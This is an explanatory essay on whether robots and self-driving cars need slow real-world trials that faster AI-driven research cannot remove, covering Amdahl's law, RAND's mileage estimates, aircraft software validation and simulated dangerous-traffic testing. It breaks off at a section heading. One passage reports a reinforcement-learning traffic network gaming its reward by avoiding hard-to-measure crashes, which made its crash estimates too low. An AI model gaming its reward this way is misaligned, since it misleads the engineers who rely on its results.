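# Do robots need costly real-world trials that faster research cannot remove?

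## The argument that robots must be tried in the real world

Engineers at companies that build robots and self-driving vehicles do part of their work at a desk, where they write code, design parts, train neural networks and run simulations. They also carry out real-world trials, running an actual robot or vehicle to gather data, measure performance, find failures or satisfy a regulator. Trials take time, machines and supervision, and sometimes they injure people.

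AI has begun to speed up desk work, at least inside the companies that make AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports a poll of 130 of the company's research staff, in which the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic, which sells the model they used, thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. If this research speedup, the factor by which AI shortens the desk part of development, grew to ten or a hundred, would useful robots arrive sooner by the same factor?

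Anthropic expects that robotics "might quickly follow" once AI systems can improve themselves. But *Physical AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says it is unclear whether progress in AI will carry over to robots at all, because the mature software, hardware and data that robots need do not yet exist at scale. Epoch AI, a research institute, surveyed what robots could do and found them in commercial use for simpler jobs such as warehouse picking, delivery and underwater navigation, but still too unreliable for widespread commercial use on harder tasks.

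The answer affects when robots could supply cheap physical labour on a very large scale, which could relieve hunger but could also give one country a decisive military lead. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that its publisher calls rough, considers robots that can build the factories that build more robots. It estimates that the first doubling of such a robot population would take around a year, and later doublings perhaps days or weeks. But this growth cannot start until robots work, and Forethought expects robots to start later and improve more slowly than AI software, partly because data on physical tasks is expensive to gather.

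### The premises

The argument for a lower limit on development time runs roughly as follows.

1. Developers can learn some facts about a robot's performance only by running the robot.
2. Such runs go at the speed of the physical world, and they cost money.
3. Faster research does not make the runs go faster.
4. Therefore, however fast research becomes, some minimum of time and money remains between the idea for a robot and a robot that works.

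The premises are hard to deny if they claim only that some real-world runs are unavoidable and take time. As a researcher puts it in *Teaching robots*, an article from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, "One minute of data takes one minute of real time." But this establishes only that there is some minimum time, which could be ten years or one afternoon. Predicting slow progress in robotics requires the stronger claim that the unavoidable runs are many, long, or both.

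Research does not speed up each real-world run, but it may reduce the total time spent on runs by making some of them unnecessary. For example, a better simulator does not make a box fall faster, but it may let researchers simulate the fall instead of dropping a real box.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a more general version of this argument in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He lists the "speed of the outside world" among the factors that limit what intelligence can achieve. Experiments on hardware and living cells can only go so fast, and many must be done in sequence because each builds on the last, so a large project may have a minimum length that cannot be reduced. He adds that intelligence may later find ways around limits that are hard in the short run.

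### Two statements of the argument

The two clearest versions of this argument specific to machines appeared in 2025. Wiseman (2025), in *And then we get the robots*, criticizes forecasts of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems in an accelerating loop. Most of these forecasts have robots arriving soon afterwards, and Wiseman complains that none includes an exact list of the problems to be solved on the way. His main point is that a computer can run the whole test when an automated researcher proposes a better way to build AI researchers, but somebody has to run a robot arm to test a better way to control it, which requires "real-world (expensive) feedback". He allows that automated researchers could reduce the problem by designing better simulated environments.

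Wiseman also argues that robot hands are much weaker and less sensitive than human ones. An average man can lift 20 kg or more in each hand, while the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 can lift 9 kg and the Shadow hand, which its makers describe as the most advanced of its kind, can lift 4 kg. A human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors, while one made by the Chinese firm Unitree has 94 sensors. Better hands will need new artificial muscles and skins, and simulation is an imperfect substitute for testing how a material holds up under a month of intense use. Wiseman therefore expects very good AI to "minimise, but not totally eliminate, iteration cycles".

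Two limits are at work here, and only one of them concerns trials. A hand that can lift 4 kg will lift 4 kg however often anyone tests it, and the remedy is a better hand. The argument from trials applies to the prototypes along the way. (One reader replied that a sufficiently capable AI could skip much of this research and simply pilot the robots, as people already do by teleoperation, that is, by controlling a robot from a distance.)

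The other statement comes from a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. They say both improve through a similar loop. A car that drives better can drive in more realistic conditions, which yields better data, which improves the driving. This process took AlphaZero a few hours and self-driving cars more than two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to safety concerns, which limited how much developers could scale up each round compared with the one before.

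The comparison is a little unfair. AlphaZero's few hours cover only a training run that followed years of research. The two decades for self-driving cars cover the technology's whole history, including long stretches when the sensors, chips and learning methods were not good enough, so they don't show how long the trials took. AlphaZero also had a perfect simulator, which no carmaker has, because the rules of chess fully define the game. The argument still holds, though, because a developer can let a chess program lose a million games overnight but cannot let a car learn by crashing. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore limit their claim to applications that developers cannot easily simulate and in which errors have serious consequences.

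### Simulators and the gap they leave

Whether robots need real-world trials depends on how much of that work a simulator can replace. A simulator is software that uses physics equations or recorded data to predict the results of a robot's actions. Engineers can use it to train and test a policy, the program (usually a neural network) that turns the robot's sensor readings into actions. Simulators are attractive because they are fast. Modern ones run thousands of simulated robots at once and faster than real time, according to *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of the field by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025).

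Aljalbout and colleagues separate two things that people tend to run together. One is the difference between the simulated world and the real one. The other is the difference in how well a given policy does in each, which they write as

G = |J_sim − J_real|

where J is the total reward that the policy can expect to collect, with later rewards counting for less. This second quantity is the sim-to-real gap. If a policy grasps 90 objects out of 100 in the simulator and 60 out of 100 on the actual arm, the gap is 30 points.

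No simulator reproduces the world exactly, but an inexact one might still replace a real-world trial. A policy that tolerates a range of frictions and weights may work on the robot even if the simulator had both slightly wrong. However, a policy can also score well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's mistakes, then fail on hardware and possibly hurt someone.

### Five jobs that trials do

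Trials do at least five different jobs, and a method that takes over one of them may be useless for the next.

The most familiar purpose of real-world trials is to supply training data. Developers of language models could use trillions of words of text already on the internet. Robots need records of touch, precise motion and contact with objects, and gathering these at scale is slow and expensive, as Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) points out. Aljalbout and colleagues attribute this to the cost of hardware, the dependence on people and the difficulty of automating the collection. Some of the most useful data comes from a person taking over when the robot struggles, so each robot may also need a supervisor.

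Teams also use trials to measure performance, which can take many runs. If one policy succeeds 80% of the time and its successor 85%, a team needs about 900 runs of each to detect the improvement with the usual statistical confidence. At two minutes a run, that takes 60 hours of robot time. Jang (2021), a roboticist who had opposed simulation on principle, spent three years on a project that did most of its iterating on real robots. The project succeeded, but he came away convinced that general-purpose robotics now needs offline evaluation, which means scoring a policy without running the robot.

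Simulators can also miss failures that nobody foresaw, because they contain only what their makers thought to include. Irpan (2024), in *tragedies of reality*, argues that reality itself, more than experimental hardware, makes robotics hard. He quotes the roboticist Benjamin Holson, who calls the physical world "global mutable state", meaning data that anything can change at any moment and that a robot's software can observe only unreliably. For example, a battery's voltage drops under load and with age, which leaves the robot's joints weaker than the policy assumes, and simulators rarely model this. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar problem in medicine, where a tool for predicting sepsis used whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics as one of its inputs. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Rare failures are the hardest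 to test for, because most test programmes would never encounter them.

Robots also wear out. A joint that works perfectly in its first week may loosen in its tenth. Engineers call a breakdown caused by accumulated use a wear-out failure, and it appears only after many hours on the same machine. Aljalbout and colleagues list changes in stiffness, vibration and backlash (the play between gear teeth) among the effects that simulators typically leave out.

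Finally, developers run trials to get permission to deploy their robots. Regulators want evidence that a machine is safe enough for a stated use, and gathering that evidence is called validation. The developer has to convince the regulator, even if it already knows the robot is safe. A simulator that predicts accidents perfectly doesn't help a company get approval until the regulator trusts the simulator.

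### Money and calendar time

The second premise groups time and money together, but a company can sometimes save time by spending more money. Suppose that a policy needs 10,000 hours of recorded practice. One robot running day and night would take nearly 14 months to supply it, while a hundred robots would take a little over four days. The number of robot-hours is the same, but the company has to pay for more robots to finish sooner. If all trials were like this, the argument would show that developing robots is expensive, but not that it must be slow.

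Some trials can't be divided among many machines. To learn the state of a gearbox after 10,000 hours of use, engineers have to run one for 10,000 hours. Running a hundred gearboxes side by side shows how much individual units vary, but not what happens after more hours than any of them has run. Engineers can age parts faster with heavier loads, but only by assuming that the parts then fail in the same way. A series of trials is also hard to speed up with money when each design depends on the result of the last. Safety can rule out a large fleet too, because a company that can afford ten thousand unproven cars still shouldn't put them all on the road. And a company can't buy machines that nobody has built yet. Forethought estimates that even a perfect humanoid robot would be years away from production in the millions.

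### Amdahl's law

A formula from computing puts numbers on the part that remains. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors speeds up only those parts of a calculation that can run side by side. *The performance wall of parallelized sequential computing* (2019) notes that the rule holds for activities that have nothing to do with computers, so long as one measures the parts as shares of time. For a cycle of robot development it reads

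S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the cycle that AI speeds up, s is the factor by which AI speeds it up, and S is the speedup of the cycle as a whole. As s grows without limit, p/s vanishes and S approaches 1/(1 − p). *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same ceiling to office work done with AI, with human judgement on unfamiliar problems as the part that stays slow. In robotics the physical trials play that role.

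To use round numbers for illustration, if physical trials take up 40% of a cycle's time, p is 0.6, and unlimited research speedup makes the cycle at most 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as fast. If half of those trials move into simulation and speed up along with the other desk work, the limit rises to 1/0.2 = 5. Smaller research speedups give the following results.

| Share of the cycle in physical trials | Research 4 times faster | Research 10 times faster | Research unlimited |
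|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 10% | 3.1 | 5.3 | 10 |

A team that does research four times faster and halves its physical trials gains as much as a team that does research infinitely fast but keeps all its trials.

The formula describes a single cycle, but total time also depends on the number of cycles. If a robot needs 20 cycles of ten weeks, with six weeks at the desk and four in trials, development takes 200 weeks. Instant research would cut that to 80. If better analysis also reduced the number of cycles to 8, the total would fall to 32 weeks, making development more than six times faster even though each trial still takes four weeks. The number of cycles could also rise. Anthropic reports that its staff, working with capable models, now have far more ideas than they can pursue. A robotics laboratory with the same surplus might queue more candidates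 for the same few machines, unless it has a simulator good enough to screen them first.

The 40% need not stay fixed either. Developers run many physical trials because a trial is cheaper than writing a simulator to replace it, and cheap AI labour would make simulators cheaper to write. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) similarly concludes that scarce training data will slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it. Simulators would presumably replace the easy trials first. The remaining trials would tend to be long wear tests and trials that regulators require, which are also the ones that extra machines do least to shorten.

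## RAND's estimate of the miles needed to prove a car safe

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organization RAND, is the best-known attempt to estimate how long validation takes. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel before their driving record alone proved them as safe as human drivers. Their answers ranged from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles.

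The numbers are so large because human drivers cause very few deaths per mile. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on American roads in 2013, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015 without a death. Human drivers would average 0.014 deaths over that distance, so the fleet's record showed almost nothing about whether its cars were less deadly.

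### A record without deaths

Suppose that a car has a fixed chance F of causing a death in any given mile. Its chance of getting through one mile safely is R = 1 − F, and its chance of getting through n miles safely is R^n. As the miles mount up this number shrinks, and at some point luck stops being a believable explanation for a clean record. Testers often draw the line where a car that only matched the benchmark would have a 5% chance of such a record, and they call this 95% confidence. Writing C for the confidence,

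1 − C = R^n, and so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

With a fatality rate F of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and a confidence level C of 0.95, the required distance n is 275 million miles. Because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(R) is almost exactly −F, n is about 3/F. The car must therefore drive without a death for about three times the average distance between deaths, which is 92 million miles for human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour cover about 22 million miles a year, so they would need 12.5 years.

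Kalra and Paddock call this a lower bound, and a car only moderately safer than human drivers would probably need more miles. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would cause three deaths on average in 275 million miles, and would have a one in twenty chance of causing none and passing the test. A car twice as safe would pass about 22% of the time, and one ten times as safe about 74%.

### Counting deaths

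Since real cars will sometimes kill people, testers may prefer to estimate the death rate from the deaths that occur. If they count x deaths, the 95% margin of error on the count is about 1.96√x, which is 1.96/√x as a share of the count. To know the rate to within 20%, they need

1.96/√x = 0.2, and so x = (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96

If people died at the same rate as with human drivers, the hundred cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years, to reach 96 deaths. A regulator would be very unlikely to approve a test that required that many deaths.

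Showing that a car is better than human drivers can take longer still. If H is the human death rate and L is the car's true rate, the distance is

n = L × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − L))²

The 1.645 keeps the risk of approving a car that is no safer than human drivers at 5%, and the 0.842 gives a car that is safer an 80% chance of passing. For a car 20% safer than human drivers, n is just over 11 billion miles, or more than 500 years. Without the 0.842, n falls to 5 billion miles, but the safer car then has only a 50% chance of passing.

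Because the formula squares the difference between the two rates, small improvements take far more miles to prove. A 5% improvement takes 215 billion miles. Halving the death rate takes a little over 1 billion, though the approximation behind the formula becomes rough when testers expect so few deaths. The 11 billion figure therefore depends heavily on the choice of a 20% improvement.

The human benchmark is also open to question. The American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because people were driving better-designed cars, and it could fall further during a test. Goodall (2021), of the Virginia Transportation Research Council, objects to using the average because it includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car that merely matches it is "somewhere between drunk and sober". According to Kalra and Paddock, alcohol plays a part in about 41%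 of fatal crashes. Simply removing those deaths from the benchmark would raise the required distance from 275 million miles to roughly 470 million.

### Bigger fleets and smaller harms

RAND assumed a fleet of a hundred cars, which was larger than any known in 2016. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, roughly the scale of Waymo's driverless taxi service.

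| What the record must show | Harm counted | Miles | 100 cars nonstop | 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, with no failures | Deaths | 275 million | 12.5 years | 16 months |
| | Reported injuries | 3.9 million | 2 months | 1 week |
| | Reported crashes | 1.6 million | 1 month | 3 days |
| Rate known to within 20% | Deaths | 8.8 billion | 400 years | 42 years |
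| | Reported injuries | 125 million | 5.7 years | 7 months |
| | Reported crashes | 51 million | 2.3 years | 3 months |
| 20% better than human drivers | Deaths | 11 billion | 500 years | 54 years |
| | Reported injuries | 161 million | 7.3 years | 9 months |
| | Reported crashes | 65 million | 3 years | 4 months |

A company can divide test miles among many cars, so spending more money shortens the testing. About 950 cars driving nonstop would cover 4 million miles a week. But a fleet of that size is hard to justify, or to pay for, unless it carries passengers. Kalra and Paddock said that developers could not drive the miles needed to prove a car safe before releasing it to the public. The larger fleet doesn't refute them, because a company would largely have released its cars by the time it had a fleet that size.

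The choice of which harm to measure matters even more than the size of the fleet. Crashes are about 170 times as common as deaths, so evidence about them accumulates about 170 times as fast. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Bishop (2016) suggested that crashes may be the measure to use. He pointed out that seat belts and air bags prevent many crashes from becoming fatal, and that driverless cars will still have them. He read RAND's graph as showing that about 1 million miles would be needed, which 100 cars could drive in a year at 10,000 miles each.

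Crash rates can stand in for death rates if self-driving cars' crashes turn fatal about as often as human drivers' crashes do, but that may not be true. A car that avoids minor collisions but very occasionally fails to see a pedestrian would have few crashes but a high death rate. Drivers also leave 60% of crashes unreported, by one estimate, so a test fleet that logs every bump looks worse than it is. Seven of the 11 crashes that Google's fleet had in its 1.3 million miles were too minor to require an official report. Injuries are perhaps the best compromise, because they are closer to what people fear and still 70 times as common as deaths.

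### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers who certify aircraft had met this difficulty long before. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for 10 billion hours on average before it fails, and testers must see at least one failure to measure that average. This would take 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Butler and Finelli thought that budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

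Testers also repair the faults they find, and Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the resulting improvement in one program. It failed on almost every input at first and on fewer than one in a thousand after six repairs. If the trend continued, the program would become reliable enough after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why fixing faults improves reliability less and less as testing continues. Testing reveals the faults that cause frequent failures first, which leaves the rare ones. In one command and control system, extending the testing nearly twelvefold improved the average time between failures by a factor of only 3.6. Littlewood and Strigini also show that, with no other evidence, a program that has run for t hours without failing has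 an even chance of running for another t hours without failing, so an assessor who wants even odds of a billion more hours must first observe a billion hours without failure.

Cars have an easier safety target than aircraft. At 25 miles an hour, a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles is about one death in 3.7 million hours. Critical aircraft systems must usually have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, a requirement about 270 times as strict. A large taxi fleet can therefore gather in 16 months the sort of evidence that no aircraft maker could gather in a lifetime of testing.

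### Updates, new cities and prior evidence

All of RAND's formulas assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same throughout the test. But developers keep revising the software, and a strict tester might, with good reason, ask them to restart the count after each revision. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do, and they see no way to become confident in a repair except to run the software for a long time without the repair causing a failure. They add that test results carry over only if the test conditions resemble those of later use; summer driving, for example, shows little about how safe a car is in winter.

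Restarting the mile count from zero seems too harsh, though, when the new version differs from the old one by a small change that engineers have checked. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) describe a way to give partial credit for the old miles. Their Bayesian method starts from what an assessor believes before the test and updates that belief as results come in. The assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method uses the least favourable starting point consistent with them.

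Take a single version of the car to begin with. Suppose that the assessor has confidence θ that the car meets its design goal, a death rate of ε, and wants to know whether it meets the human benchmark p. In the least favourable case, the car either just meets the goal or just misses the benchmark. After n miles without a death, the odds that it meets the benchmark are very nearly

θ/(1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n)

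Zhao and colleagues set the goal at a hundredth of the human death rate. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets this goal has odds of 9 to 1, and needs odds of 19 to 1 to be 95% confident. That means multiplying the odds by 2.1, which takes 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who starts out 10% confident has to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles, well above RAND's 275 million.

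Most of the saving comes from starting out 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than people. Someone who is nearly sure of that before the car has driven on a public road needs little further evidence. The paper suggests that this confidence could come from simulation, or from simple backup systems that bring the car to a safe stop and can be verified by conventional engineering methods. It also suggests checking how often similar systems with similar evidence turned out to be safe, but nobody had a long history of driverless cars to check. The method also becomes much more demanding once people die. To support a death rate 20% below the human one after 43 deaths, it requires 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion under the standard calculation.

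For updates, Zhao and colleagues suppose that the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. The number of miles the new version must drive then depends on how confident the assessor is that it is no worse than the old one. An assessor who is certain needs no further miles, one who is 99% confident needs about 19 million, and one who is 80% confident needs about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because the assessor was 90% confident that the old version met its design goal, but has only the weaker comparison with the old version to support the new one. The same figures apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

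At 4 million miles a week, 19 million miles take five weeks and 170 million take ten months. A company that produced an improved version every month could never finish testing one before the next arrived, so faster research could make validation harder. But the gap between 80% and 99% depends on analysis. Engineers who could show at their desks that an update had broken nothing would avoid 150 million miles of driving, and AI might well help them do it.

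In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back on their earlier paper and grant that cheap computers now make very long simulated tests possible. The doubt is then whether the test equipment and the program that judges the answers are reliable. They also say they never set a fixed numerical limit on what engineers can prove, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence.

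### Releasing cars before the proof is complete

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot show that self-driving cars are safe. Instead of asking the public to wait for billions of miles of test driving, they called for other methods, including accelerated and simulated testing, along with pilot programmes and regulations that change as evidence comes in. Even with these methods, they expected some uncertainty to remain when the cars went on sale.

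In a second RAND project, Kalra and Groves (2017) documented a model that projects road deaths under different assumptions about when self-driving cars arrive, how fast people adopt them and how fast they improve (*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*). RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of the 500 futures that they examined. In one, cars 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until they are nearly perfect, sales begin in 2040, and the cars save 580,000 lives. Releasing the cars early saved more lives in the long run in every future examined, and in most of them it also saved more in the short run.

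Kalra thinks the right safety threshold probably lies somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, because one notorious crash could turn the public against the technology. RAND discloses that her husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing self-driving vehicles, and says he had no influence on the work.

Nobody could apply the 10% rule by counting deaths. By the formula in the 2016 report, proving a 10% improvement would take about 51 billion miles, or some 245 years at 4 million miles a week. RAND admits that no accepted method exists for telling when a car has reached such a threshold. A regulator following this advice would have to rely on injuries, crashes and simulation, and accept that some of the cars it approved might be less safe than human drivers.

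The case for early release also rests on the assumption that cars improve mainly by driving, so that a large fleet on the road improves faster than a small one in testing. This was reasonable in 2017. But if faster research and better simulators could take a car from 10% safer to 90% safer in two years without a large fleet, the wait would be two years instead of twenty, and far fewer people would die because of it.

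## Testing cars against simulated dangerous traffic

RAND's totals run to billions of miles largely because most of those miles are uneventful. Testers would need far fewer if they could drive only the dangerous ones and still work out how often the car would crash in ordinary traffic.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues surround a car with simulated drivers who behave dangerously much more often than real ones, then correct the results for the extra danger. They report needing 1,000 to 100,000 times fewer tests than in ordinary traffic. If that holds for real roads, most of the miles in RAND's calculation are unnecessary.

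### Weighting each crash

The correction is a standard statistical method called importance sampling. Suppose that a driver in the next lane cuts in dangerously on one trip in 10,000, and that the car under test crashes in half of those cases. In ordinary simulated traffic, the car would crash once in 20,000 trips. If testers make the simulated driver cut in on one trip in 10, the car crashes once in 20 trips. Dangerous cut-ins are now 1,000 times as common as in reality, so testers count each crash as a thousandth of a crash. This gives the correct rate of one crash in 20,000 trips, and testers need far fewer trips to estimate it.

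In general, let x stand for everything the other vehicles do during a test, P(x) for its probability in ordinary traffic and q(x) for its probability in the dangerous traffic. A crash during x gets the weight

W(x) = P(x) / q(x)

and the estimated crash rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of tests. The simulated drivers choose a manoeuvre every tenth of a second, so W is a product of one such ratio for each step. The ratio is 1 whenever the simulator leaves the drivers alone. The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, if q(x) is above zero for everything that can both happen in traffic and cause a crash. Testers may make a dangerous manoeuvre rarer or more common, but they may not leave it out.

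In their basic experiment, Feng and colleagues had a simulated car drive 400 metres along a two-lane highway. It crashed 1.58 times per 10 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic and 3.21 times per thousand in the dangerous traffic, so on average a crash in the dangerous traffic counted as about 1/20,000 of an ordinary one.

The testers wanted to know the crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence. By the counting rule that RAND used, this takes (1.645/0.3)² ≈ 30 crashes, or 190 million tests in ordinary traffic. In the dangerous traffic, they needed only 91,000 tests on average, about 2,100 times fewer. Crashes were about 20,000 times more frequent in the dangerous traffic, but the saving was smaller because the crashes had uneven weights. A few crashes with large weights can dominate the total, so the testers needed about 290 crashes instead of 30 to reach the same precision.

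The quicker method cuts the distance from 47 million miles to about 23,000, but both figures are for simulated driving. Feng and colleagues checked the method against 234 million ordinary tests run on computers, and the two agreed on the crash rate, the mix of crash types and the severity of the impacts. The factor of 2,100 is therefore a saving in computer time. The simulated tests can replace miles on real roads only if the ordinary simulated traffic resembles real traffic.

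### Training the dangerous drivers

In Feng and colleagues' simulation, a neural network sets the probability that the most threatening vehicle near the car being tested makes a dangerous move. All the other vehicles drive normally. The network is trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with a numerical reward, which is highest when the simulated traffic gives the steadiest estimate of the crash rate.

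Learning from crashes is hard when they are rare, because nearly all the training data is irrelevant to them. Feng and colleagues therefore discard every moment when no action by the other vehicles would noticeably change the chance of a crash, and join the remaining moments together. In one of their examples, a vehicle cuts in, 2.8 seconds pass without danger, and then another vehicle changes lanes and causes a crash. The network learns from the two manoeuvres as if the second had immediately followed the first.

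They compared their method with ordinary reinforcement learning on a simpler task, in which a network controlled the eight nearest vehicles and tried to make the car crash. Their method discarded 99.3% of all time steps, including every step of 80.5% of the runs. The network learned to cause crashes with this method but made no progress with the ordinary one, which used all the data. Steps are discarded only during training, so the car still drives through every moment of a test.

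A network can also earn this reward by creating traffic that avoids the crashes that are hardest to measure, which makes the estimate very steady but too low. When Feng and colleagues trained the network on traffic that it controlled, it underestimated the crash rate. They solved this by collecting the training data from separate traffic that behaved the same way throughout, with the most threatening vehicle making its dangerous move 1% of the time.

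### Results on the test track

The table gives the number of tests needed to know the crash rate to within 30%.

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Dangerous traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated highway, two lanes, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated highway, three lanes, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
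| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

For the last two rows, Feng and colleagues used a real Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source driving program. It drove on a 4 km highway loop in Ypsilanti, Michigan, and at Mcity, the University of Michigan's imitation town in Ann Arbor. A computer simulated the other traffic and radioed each virtual vehicle's position to the Lincoln. The Lincoln braked and steered as if the vehicles were there, and could crash into them without damage. Mcity's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) announced that the method could reduce test miles by 99.99%.

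The reductions on the tracks look much larger than those in simulation, but the track tests used simpler traffic. Even 10,000 laps would have been too many for a university group, so Feng and colleagues replaced the traffic model they had fitted to recorded driving with randomized versions of two standard formulas, one for following a vehicle and one for changing lanes.

The simpler traffic seems to have been very gentle. If ordinary testing needs 30 crashes, and 30 crashes take 25 million laps, the Lincoln would crash about once in 2 million miles. By the human crash rate given in the paper, that would make a university research car four times safer than the average American driver. In 2026 several of the same researchers tested a later version of Autoware in a more realistic simulation of Mcity. They estimate that it crashes about once in 330 miles (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral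 Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*). The two figures are about 6,000 times apart. They don't contradict each other, because the software, the route and the traffic all differed, but the simulated traffic may account for much of the gap.

### Dangers missing from the model

Feng and colleagues define "unbiased" as giving the same answer on average as ordinary simulated traffic. If that traffic never includes a mattress falling off a truck, the dangerous version won't either, and weighting the results can't correct for the missing crashes. Running more tests makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this error.

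They cite a scheme that divides driving conditions into six layers, but their model mainly covers two, the shape of the road and the vehicles moving on it. It mostly leaves out the others, which include weather and temporary changes to the road. They say the method could cover other layers with more data. The Lincoln also received the other vehicles' positions by radio, so the track tests examined its decisions but not its ability to detect vehicles, and they would not have revealed whether it missed one truck in a thousand.

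Dangers missing from a simulator matter more as the car improves. If a car crashes 10 times per million miles and the simulator includes the causes of 9 of those crashes, its estimate is only 10% too low. If engineers then use the simulator to eliminate 99% of the crashes it can produce, the simulated rate falls to 0.09 per million miles but the real rate falls only to 1.09, so the estimate is too low by a factor of about 12. A simulator accurate enough to improve a bad car may therefore be too inaccurate to certify a good one, and faster research would bring developers to this limit sooner.

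Road testing reveals some of the dangers missing from simulated tests. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo reviews situations from road testing and adds new ones to its database of test scenarios. Its engineers also use records of past crashes and near-crashes to try to identify hazards before any road testing begins.

### Fitting the traffic to crash records

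A traffic model needs data on how people drive. Feng and colleagues built theirs from two large sets of University of Michigan recordings of ordinary driving. Such recordings provide good data on how drivers follow one another and change lanes, but they contain very few crashes, the events that matter most in safety testing.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), the companion to the Autoware test, explains how Liu and colleagues fill this gap by adding human error by hand. At each step, every simulated driver has some chance of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The researchers then adjust how often each kind of error occurs until the simulated crashes match the official statistics. If R_k is the real frequency of crash type k, A_ki is the contribution of error i to it, and I_i is the factor by which they scale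 that error up or down, they choose the factors that minimize

Σ_k | Σ_i A_ki × I_i − R_k |

They keep each factor between 0.5 and 2, run the simulation again with the new error rates, and repeat until the crash types settle.

Simulated human drivers in the finished model crash 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan over five years. Liu and colleagues say this confirms that the simulation is realistic, but the match is weaker evidence than it seems because they had tuned the model to crash statistics. A better test would be to tune the model on one city and see whether it predicts crashes in another, though this would still cover only crashes between human drivers. People may behave differently around a driverless car, for example by pulling out in front of it because they expect it to stop.

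According to *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026), simulations of dangerous traffic also often leave out the driver's emergency response in the last second before a crash, so the simulated driver continues into the collision when a real one would brake or swerve. The paper's system, CrashSim, looks up records of real crashes in similar situations and uses them to guide the simulated drivers.

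Liu and colleagues ran about 3,500 laps of Mcity with Autoware, which took around 936 hours on rented cloud servers. They found 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. At that rate, ordinary simulated traffic would produce 30 crashes in 10,000 miles, so the traffic hardly needed to be made more dangerous. The test is therefore little evidence of how well the method would work for a good car. A car as safe as a human driver would need about 10 million miles in ordinary traffic to produce 30 crashes, so the method would save a great deal of simulated driving.

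The laps did expose faults that nobody had been looking for. In a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes replanned its path around an entering vehicle and then got stuck, but only when the two were in a particular position. Its developers fixed the bug after Liu and colleagues reported it. Finding faults this way doesn't require an accurate traffic model. The bug was real however often vehicles enter roundabouts in that position, whereas a crash-rate estimate would be wrong if the simulator got that frequency wrong.

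In most of this testing, Autoware again received the positions of other vehicles directly. The exception was a small trial on the Mcity track with a Tesla Model 3, which had to rely on its own cameras. The researchers sent a dummy car and a dummy child into its path on low robotic platforms, and the Tesla avoided them in all ten tests.

### Learned driving simulators

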